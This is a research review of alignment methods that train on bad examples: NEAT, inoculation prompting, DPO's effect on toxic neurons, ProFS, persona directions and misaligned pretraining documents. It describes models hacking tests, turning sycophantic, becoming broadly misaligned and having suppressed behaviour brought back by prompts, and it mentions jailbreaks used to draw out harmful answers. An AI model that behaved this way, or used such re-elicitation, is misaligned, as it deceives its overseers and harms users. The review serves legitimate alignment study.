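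Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative-Prompt-Driven Alignment for Generative Language Model*, wanted worse rejected answers than public datasets contain. By a reward model's scores, the two answers differed by more than 1 point in only about a quarter of the pairs in a widely used dataset. Their method, NEAT, tells the model to be a "helpless and harmful chatbot" during training and adds its answers to the existing ones. A reward model then ranks all the answers to each question, and the loss is

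$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x) + a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + b\,\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{worst}} \mid x)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are positive weights, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$ penalises the model for giving a worse answer a higher average log-probability per token than a better one. The last term is gradient ascent on the worst answer. Unlike NPO, it has no built-in limit, so only the other two terms keep the model from degrading.

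They did so in this experiment, which used the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. A higher reward is better.

| Training | Perplexity | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.2 | −4.96 |
| DPO | 18.6 | −4.05 |
| RRHF (ranking without bad prompts) | 16.9 | −3.91 |
| NEAT | 14.5 | −3.43 |
| NEAT with a good prompt as well | 14.7 | −2.56 |

Adding a prompt for good answers raised the reward by more than NEAT's gain over RRHF. Qiao and colleagues also used a reward model to choose the training answers, which favours NEAT over DPO in this comparison. In a separate test on 30 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged NEAT better than DPO 20 times and worse 6 times. It judged NEAT better than RRHF 18 times and worse 9 times, a difference that could be chance. They didn't test NEAT without its penalty term, so that term's contribution is unknown.

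If a model writes something absurdly harmful only when told to, it usually gives that answer a very low probability without the instruction, so training against that answer risks the squeezing effect.

### When the model refuses to write the bad answers

Yang and colleagues could easily get harmful answers because their model had no safety training. A well-aligned model often refuses, even when given a harmful prompt. Labelling responses by prompt then produces pairs in which both responses are refusals but one is marked as rejected. Razin and colleagues found that training mostly on such pairs made models refuse less.

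In *From Threat to Tool*, Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) tested models on four collections of harmful prompts without using jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around safety training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers about 2% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about 5%. Because harmful answers were so rare, they used jailbreaks to collect the rejected answers and used the model's own refusals as the chosen ones. A safety classifier removed any pair in which the chosen answer was unsafe or the rejected one was safe. Training on the remaining pairs made models more resistant to harmful prompts, with little effect on general benchmarks such as MMLU. But such benchmarks don't show whether a model has begun to refuse harmless questions, which is a natural risk when every chosen answer is a refusal.

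### Emergent Alignment: catching bad answers during fine-tuning

Kolář's method, Emergent Alignment, doesn't need to provoke bad answers because it waits for them to appear. While a model is learning a new task, it also answers general questions. A self-assessment step, which relies on a frozen copy of the model, then checks whether the motive, reasoning and result were ethical. If they weren't, the method generates an ethical alternative, and the two answers become a preference pair. Each training step combines the task with these pairs:

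$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

(The paper prints the DPO term without its minus sign. Taken literally, that would train the model towards the misaligned answers.)

Kolář tested this on Qwen3-4B while fine-tuning it on code-hacking examples, which tend to cause emergent misalignment. The model learned the coding task just as well as with ordinary training, and the run took about 3% longer. The paper gives no scores for the failed attempts that used good answers alone. The table shows the average alignment scores from five runs per method, where higher is better.

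| Method | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| Emergent Alignment | 91 ± 0.7 |
| Representation engineering (steering the model's internal activity) | 90 ± 0.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 88 ± 0.2 |
| Constitutional AI (self-correction by written principles) | 87 ± 2.0 |
| Honest confessions (training the model to admit misbehaviour) | 86 ± 1.5 |
| None | 85 ± 2.1 |

The lead over representation engineering is about as large as the variation between runs. The model also scored 85 without protection, so there was little misalignment to prevent in this scenario. The results support the method in this one setting, but they don't show that it is better than its closest alternatives.

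In another test, Kolář first let the misalignment develop and then applied the method to versions of the model saved at different stages. All of them returned to aligned behaviour. The wording of the self-check made little difference, as a version of Asimov's fictional laws of robotics worked about as well as asking what Jesus would do.

### Inoculation prompting: asking for the bad behaviour during training

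Inoculation prompting also starts from bad answers, but it trains the model to give them. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then trains on the bad answers with the ordinary SFT loss, which has no term that lowers the probability of any answer. Users later run the model without the instruction.

Two groups published the idea of inoculation prompting in October 2025 under nearly the same title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who proposed the name, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training example came with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

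They then applied the method to emergent misalignment, using three datasets that contained insecure code, solutions that cheat on tests, and unpopular tastes in art and music. On all three, training under a system prompt describing a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced broad misalignment, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested four settings in which the training answers teach something useful along with a fault. The last column shows the correlation between how strongly a prompt brings out the fault before training and how well it prevents the model from learning the fault.

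| Task | Model | Fault in the training data | Result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Qwen-2-7B base | Every solution passes the visible test by hard-coding its answer | More correct solutions and less cheating; two of four prompts beat the untrained model | 0.57 (on Mixtral) |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Reviews that mention ambiance always have high ratings | Best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy | 0.90 |
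| Greatest common divisors | Gemma 2B Instruct | The user's proposed answer is always right | Most prompts that said the user was right reduced sycophancy, usually at a small cost in accuracy | 0.57 |
| Replies to Reddit posts | Qwen-2-7B base | Replies are persuasive but toxic | Four of five prompts lowered harassment scores more than a safety instruction at test time did | 0.69 |

Unrelated instructions, such as a request to answer in English, worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. But small changes in wording can matter a lot. In the divisor task, an instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked, but one to "respond" as if it were correct was far less effective.

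### Why asking for a behaviour can prevent it

Both groups argue that the instruction removes the pressure to learn the behaviour. If an instruction to be toxic raises a toxic word's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, SFT's push on the word's logit falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so training puts much less pressure on the model's general character to change.

Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on one of these invented associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned it. The correlations in the table also fit the explanation.

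Other results fit this explanation less well. None of the prompts made the Qwen base model cheat on the Python tests before training, yet they still prevented it from learning to cheat. In the divisor task, three prompts brought out a lot of sycophancy but prevented little of it. The model may also learn to connect the behaviour with the instruction, much as conditional training connects toxic text with a marker. It would then be less likely to show the behaviour without the instruction.

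With inoculation prompting, a model can learn from bad answers without learning to behave badly by default, even if training makes those answers more likely. The result depends on what the prompt leads the model to expect. Because the method has no negative term, it can't push probability towards unintended answers or collapse as gradient ascent can. It also keeps what is useful in a flawed answer. The hard-coded solutions probably taught the Qwen model Python syntax and how to follow instructions, which a penalty on the whole answer would have suppressed along with the cheating.

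The drawback of inoculation prompting is that the model practises the bad behaviour. Wichers and colleagues found that the model sometimes became more willing to comply with harmful prompts. They also note that a developer has to know about the fault in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakened the protection. Inoculation mainly keeps the model from learning a new behaviour, whereas a penalty can target one it already has.

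### How the behaviour comes back

Later work has found that a prompt can bring back the suppressed behaviour, so a developer who tests only the default setting would miss it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) inoculated models against training data that would otherwise make them identify as Hitler. Without a system prompt, none did. With the inoculation prompt they did so 90% of the time, and slight paraphrases had a similar effect. The rate of broader misalignment was 2% without a system prompt, compared with 11% in models that had no inoculation, but it rose to 13% under some evaluation prompts. In a version with a different inoculation prompt, even an instruction to act as a helpful, honest and harmless model made misalignment much more common.

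Tan and colleagues had seen a similar effect. When they told an inoculated model that it writes insecure code, it showed broad misalignment, even though that sentence had not appeared in training.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out bad medical advice or broader misalignment before training, possibly because aligned models reject harmful requests in this setting too. The researchers generated ten rewordings of one prompt and kept the version that drew out the most misalignment.

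The 2025 experiments by Wichers and colleagues covered only supervised fine-tuning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning. In a test with two tasks, it reduced misalignment more than the paper's own method, although results varied considerably between runs. The model's ability to follow instructions improved steadily with or without the inoculation prompt. Adding a set of instructions to every test question sharply raised misalignment in the untreated model but barely changed it in the inoculated one, so some prompt changes do not bring the behaviour back.

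*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) looked for what distinguishes prompts that bring a behaviour back after inoculation prompting. It compared the model's internal activity just before an answer with its activity under the inoculated training prompts. The closer the match, the more strongly a prompt brought the behaviour back, and the match predicted this effect better than similarity in wording or meaning. The evidence is a correlation from two behaviours and two sizes of Qwen2.5, so it doesn't prove that the internal match causes the behaviour to return.

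## What the experiments show about how models represent unwanted behaviour

If a prompt can bring back a behaviour after inoculation, the model must still be able to produce it. Methods that make bad answers less likely may also leave that ability in place, since unlearned facts returned after brief retraining. Researchers have looked for traces of bad behaviour by testing what a model learns from text it sees only as a bad example, and by reading or changing the network's internal activity.

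### Passwords that a model saw only as bad examples

Jailbreaks usually bring out text that a model could already write before its safety training. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tests whether a model can learn something new from penalised examples and write it later. For instance, a developer who penalises an AI for exploiting a bug in the company's code might teach it where the bug is.

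Roger used Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from a set of 26. The training had three phases:

1. Fine-tuning on random passwords after the word "regular", until the model did as well as guessing allows.
2. DPO after the word "regular", with random passwords as the chosen answers and 2,560 particular passwords as the rejected ones. During this phase Roger froze the second half of the network.
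3. Fine-tuning on 95% of the rejected passwords after the word "reverse", while DPO and the training on random passwords continued.

The model saw the other 5% only as rejected answers. If it had learned nothing usable about them, it should have given each of their tokens a probability of 1/26, or 0.038, after "reverse". In phase 3 the probability peaked at about 0.043, which is 13% higher. The rise was consistent over eight runs and did not occur for new random passwords.

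The effect is tiny. Over 16 tokens, it makes a whole password about seven times as likely as a guess, but a guess is right only once in about $4 \times 10^{22}$ tries. The effect disappeared without the two prefixes or without the freezing, and it appeared only in some Pythia models and only when the withheld passwords were less than a quarter of the total. (One sentence in the paper says that Roger froze the first half of the network, but the description of the method says the second.) Freezing the later layers probably forces the early ones to memorise the passwords. In phase 3 the later layers can then learn a general rule of favouring whatever the early layers have marked as forbidden. Developers don't normally freeze half a network during preference training, so the experiment shows that such learning is possible, not that it is common.

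Roger also points out that secrets can leak more easily through a model's logits, because anyone who can see them can look for tokens with unusually low values.

### Toxic neurons after DPO

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. (This is not the Lee group that studied delta learning.) The chosen answers were GPT-2's ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and the rejected ones were continuations that PPLM had steered towards toxicity. On prompts selected to provoke toxic text, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

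Each layer of the network adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Its final state is the hidden embedding, from which the model computes the logits. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons. If $x$ is the state of the stream when the neurons read it, they add

$$\sum_i m_i\,v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x)$$

Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. When $x$ points in a similar direction to $k_i$, the activation $m_i$ is large and the neuron adds a large multiple of $v_i$. The function $g$ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative inputs into numbers at or just below zero.

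Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream, to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. To find the neurons involved in toxicity, they picked the 128 whose value vectors were most similar to the probe's toxicity direction. Many of these vectors raise the logits of swear words and insults.

DPO barely changed the toxic value vectors. Every set of weights in the network, including these vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 before and after DPO. But the toxic neurons were less active, because many small changes in earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from their key vectors. Most of this shift came from neurons that were inactive on the test prompts. If such a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and DPO moves its value vector by 0.01, the stream moves by 0.001 in the opposite direction, so a thousand neurons shifting the same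 way would move it by 1.

After DPO, the toxic neurons could still produce toxic text. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of only seven of them by 10, toxicity went back up to 0.458 and perplexity stayed at 23.3. This doesn't show that DPO had reduced toxicity by bypassing the toxic neurons, because making seven of them so much more sensitive could make almost any version of the model more toxic.

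Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this second claim on four models. (Lee is a co-author, but this is not the group that devised RLCD.) They took each model before DPO and set some of its neurons to the average activations those neurons had after DPO. If DPO works by reducing the activations of toxic neurons, changing those neurons alone should reproduce most of its effect. The table gives average toxicity scores.

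| Model | Before DPO | 256 most toxic neurons changed | All toxicity-reducing neurons changed | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect on GPT-2 Medium, but only 2.5% on Gemma and 3% on Llama. Most of the effect came from small changes spread over the whole network. Slightly more than half of the neurons added less along the toxicity direction after DPO and the rest added more, but the reductions were larger overall.

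Yang and colleagues sort the toxicity-reducing neurons into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards toxicity or away from it, and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. DPO lowered activations in the neurons that point towards toxicity and raised them in those that point away. As the table shows, changing all four groups reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did, or more. This is partly because the groups include every neuron whose change reduced toxicity and leave out every neuron whose change increased it. The result is good evidence that the effect is spread across many neurons, but it doesn't show that the four groups are natural parts of the network.

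A cruder edit without DPO reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did on all four models. The edit changed activations by 1% in the top 55% of neurons, ranked by similarity to the toxicity direction. It lowered activations for neurons that point towards toxicity and raised them for those that point away. However, the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less closely than they did after DPO.

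### Deleting the toxic directions

If DPO leaves toxic components in the network, a developer could try to delete them. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, do this with a method called ProFS. They feed matched toxic and harmless texts to the model and subtract one internal state from the other at each layer. From these differences they remove the average direction of harmless text, which mostly represents common words such as "the" and "and". They then use singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, to extract two directions for GPT-2 and ten for larger models. Finally, they edit the neurons' value vectors in the upper half or so of the network:

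$$W_{\text{new}} = (I - P)\,W$$

The matrix $W$ holds a layer's value vectors, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P$ projects onto the toxic directions. After the edit, no neuron in that layer can add anything along those directions.

On GPT-2 Medium, ProFS lowered the toxicity score from 48% to 27% using 500 pairs of texts, while DPO lowered it to 36% using 2,000. Perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5 with ProFS and hardly changed with DPO. Removing the average direction of harmless text was essential to ProFS. Without that step, toxicity fell to 10%, but perplexity rose to 95 and the model wrote nonsense.

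The comparison puts DPO at a disadvantage, because 2,000 pairs are few for it. Yang and colleagues found that DPO cut toxicity by 61% when it used the full set of about 24,600 pairs, on the same model and the same kind of prompts. ProFS cut it by 44% here. ProFS needs less data, but it left more than half of the toxicity. Some toxic text must therefore depend on directions that ProFS didn't find or on parts of the network that it didn't edit, such as the attention heads.

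ProFS also works when many of the training pairs have the wrong labels. Swapping the toxic and harmless text in a pair reverses the difference between them, but the reversed vector lies along the same line, so the method finds the same directions. But DPO got worse as Uppaal and colleagues swapped more labels, because it depends on which text in each pair is labelled toxic.

Deleting a direction is different from pushing against it. If the residual stream has a value of 3 along some direction, deletion sets the value to 0, while a push of −5 takes it to −2. Most negative signals are pushes. The two operations have had opposite effects on emergent misalignment.

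### Blocking a persona before it forms

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026) tests whether a model trained on bad advice about one subject misbehaves on others because it infers what kind of character would give such advice and then adopts that character everywhere. In the experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any training on bad advice, processes the same answer twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that describes the speaker as careful. Because the answer is identical, the difference in internal activity reflects how the speaker was described. Four directions summarise this difference in each of four subjects, and the sets for different subjects overlap about 650 times as much as random sets would.

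The study then removes these directions from the residual stream or adds them to it. A judge model counts an answer as broadly misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad fine-tuning, no intervention | 27.7% |
| Persona directions deleted throughout the fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random directions deleted throughout the fine-tuning | 27.5% |
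| Persona directions added to the original model, no fine-tuning | up to 45.4% |

Deleting the directions after the bad fine-tuning, while the model generated its answers, removed only 36% of the misalignment (margin of error 17% to 52%). So the directions seem necessary for the misalignment to form, but a model that is already misaligned can express it in other ways. The gap could also arise because late deletion is less effective.

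Editing the weights failed. One edit subtracted only the persona part of the task vector, which was 0.3% of the total weight change, and this didn't reduce misalignment. Another edit stopped the neurons from writing along the persona directions, much as ProFS does for toxicity. The edited model was as easy to push back into misalignment as the unedited one, and about 97% of the persona directions that the study extracted from it lay in the space the edit had cleared. Keeping the weight updates out of these directions during fine-tuning left 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without this constraint. The weights that produce the persona apparently lie in different directions from the activity they cause, so a developer who can detect a behaviour in a model's activity may still not know which weights to edit.

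The 0% result has a major drawback, because the fine-tuned model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give. The block may have kept it from learning to play any bad character. The study can't establish this, because the narrow behaviour was scored on the same alignment scale as the main result, so its score would fall whenever alignment rose. The random directions were also an easy control, because they probably carry less of the model's normal activity than the persona directions. All the measurements come from one model.

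Steering a model away from its persona direction during bad fine-tuning backfired in an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that the study cites. Misalignment in their 7-billion-weight model rose from 24% to 51%. They attribute this to training compensating for the push. Inoculation prompting uses the same logic in reverse. They trained only one model under each condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

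### Different directions for different domains

If models had a single "bad character" direction, a developer could monitor or block it without knowing which fault to expect. Earlier work on emergent misalignment suggested that one might exist, because models fine-tuned on different bad datasets had nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, found a kind of misalignment that doesn't fit this pattern. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on answers that are harmless in their original context. The answers in one dataset recommended choosing farm animals by sex, and those in another recommended keeping and sharing research data. The models then gave similar answers in contexts where they are harmful. After training on the farming answers, between 29%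 and 51% of the models' answers to questions about gender equality were misaligned, up from at most 3.4%. Scores on tests of general alignment barely changed.

For each dataset, Bakman and colleagues computed a misalignment direction by subtracting the model's average activity on aligned answers from its average activity on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers. The directions for gender equality, privacy and physical safety were almost at right angles to one another.

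These results are compatible with the persona study because the training data differ. Reckless medical advice is evidence of a reckless adviser, and a model can generalise that recklessness to any subject. A model trained on advice about breeding cattle gets no such evidence of bad character, so it learns only a habit that it applies too widely. The privacy fault also needed a specific remedy: adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples didn't reliably reduce it, but 50 good answers to privacy questions brought it down to about its original level. A negative signal aimed at general bad character would probably miss such faults too.

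### Traces of earlier harmful training

Two models can refuse harmful requests equally well and still differ internally. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Qwen1.5 models at three sizes. In each pair, one model had only safety training, while the other was trained on 1,000 harmful answers before receiving the same safety training. Both complied with almost none of the harmful requests in a standard test.

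The researchers used a lens, a method that translates a model's internal state partway through the network into the words it most resembles. For 800 prompts, they took the top 20 words at four points in each answer. A judge model then counted the words that named a harmful goal or a means to it, such as "phishing", without knowing which model the words came from. Human annotators checking the judge confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms.

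The models with earlier harmful training had more such words on average at all three sizes. The difference was close to zero in the first layer and larger in the middle and later layers. It was largest in the 4-billion-weight model, where it averaged 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra word in every nine lists. Near the middle of that network, it peaked at about one extra word in every four lists.

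That difference is small, although it appeared across three training runs at each size. It may also have a harmless cause, because the lens reads each model while that model writes its own refusal, and a refusal that names the danger would put dangerous words into the model's activity. Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by counting words that recognise a hazard separately from words that serve it, but a word like "phishing" can do either. The model also wouldn't necessarily use every word that the lens can read. The probing does establish that good training after bad training needn't return the network to the state it would have had without the bad training, even when the behaviour matches.

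### Should a model see bad text at all?

One way to avoid leftover traces of unwanted behaviour is to keep bad text out of pretraining. Three experiments are relevant, but they differ in what they count as bad text, when the model sees it, and what training follows. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, to the pretraining data. (This is a different Li from those who wrote on contrastive decoding and dialogue unlikelihood.) In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied what the training text says about AI systems. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reused the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a stronger model.

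| | Li and colleagues | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Olmo-1B | 6.9 billion weights | About the size of o4-mini |
| Bad text | Toxic forum posts | Documents about AIs that misbehave | The same documents |
| When the model sees it | During pretraining | Throughout pretraining | After pretraining |
| What follows | Steering or a prompt, no further training | SFT and DPO, with some safety examples | Reasoning training without safety examples |
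| What the test measures | Toxicity of generated text | Choices between a good and a bad action | The same choices, plus chats and agent tasks |

#### Toxic posts that make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues start from the fact that a network has to represent more concepts than its internal state has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure how entangled a concept is by the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and became less so as they added examples of it. So if toxicity is rare in the training data, steering a model against it is likely to disturb other concepts too.

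Researchers pretrained versions of Olmo-1B on the same amount of clean web text, plus enough 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. Using probes, they could detect toxicity about one percentage point better on average in the 25% model than in the model with no 4chan data. The 25% model also had more attention heads that were especially good at distinguishing toxic text. Without any intervention, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan rose. When the researchers steered 30 attention heads away from toxicity during generation, toxicity fell at first as the share of 4chan rose, then increased again at high shares.

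The 4chan posts were added to the clean text, so the models with more 4chan data also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. The extra text may explain some of the better probing results. The benefit also depends on steering, and without it the model is more toxic.

#### Documents about misbehaving AIs

Tice and colleagues pretrained four models: one on ordinary web text, one on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. The documents for one of these two models show an AI choosing the bad action in high-stakes situations, and the documents for the other show it choosing the good one. The researchers then asked each model to choose, as an AI assistant, between a good action and a bad one. They used two sets of questions, and the synthetic documents cover only the situations in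 the first set.

| Training text | Bad action chosen, first set | Bad action chosen, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so the 45% and 51% may reflect indifference as much as bad intentions, but the 9% can't come from guessing. Filtering helped, but much less than adding good examples did. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the bad action and rejects it, so the best model had still read a good deal about misbehaviour, along with explanations of why to avoid it.

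All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, with preference pairs from delta learning. When given a system prompt to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned documents. The model trained on misaligned documents also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, though it had started out worse on the first set. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour is easier to train away if the model represents it clearly, which is also how Li and colleagues explain their toxicity results, but they didn't look inside the models to check. Training on aligned documents also didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment when they were later trained on bad data.

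#### What remains after reasoning training

OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 of the aligned documents, another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones, and a third model on neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller.

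On most of the chat tests, which included deception and harmful advice, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs and the one trained on documents about aligned AIs got similar results. Both did at least as well as the model trained without extra documents. The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better than the one trained on documents about aligned AIs on one test of concern for human well-being, and worse on a blackmail scenario. On agent tasks, such as coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the three models' averages were not significantly different. Further reinforcement learning changed the results more than the documents had.

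This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents and added them only after pretraining, whereas Tice and colleagues used over 5 billion in their main experiment. But Tice and colleagues found that adding about 500 million tokens late gave most of the benefit, so the timing and amount probably don't explain the whole difference. The difference in tests matters more, because a choice between two written actions closely resembles the documents, and the effect faded as the tests became less like them.

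Both kinds of document helped on some chat tests. OpenAI suggests this may be because they share a subject, which could make alignment failures more salient to the model and good behaviour easier to learn during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also raises the possibility that a model trained on thousands of documents about AI safety may simply be better at recognising an alignment test.
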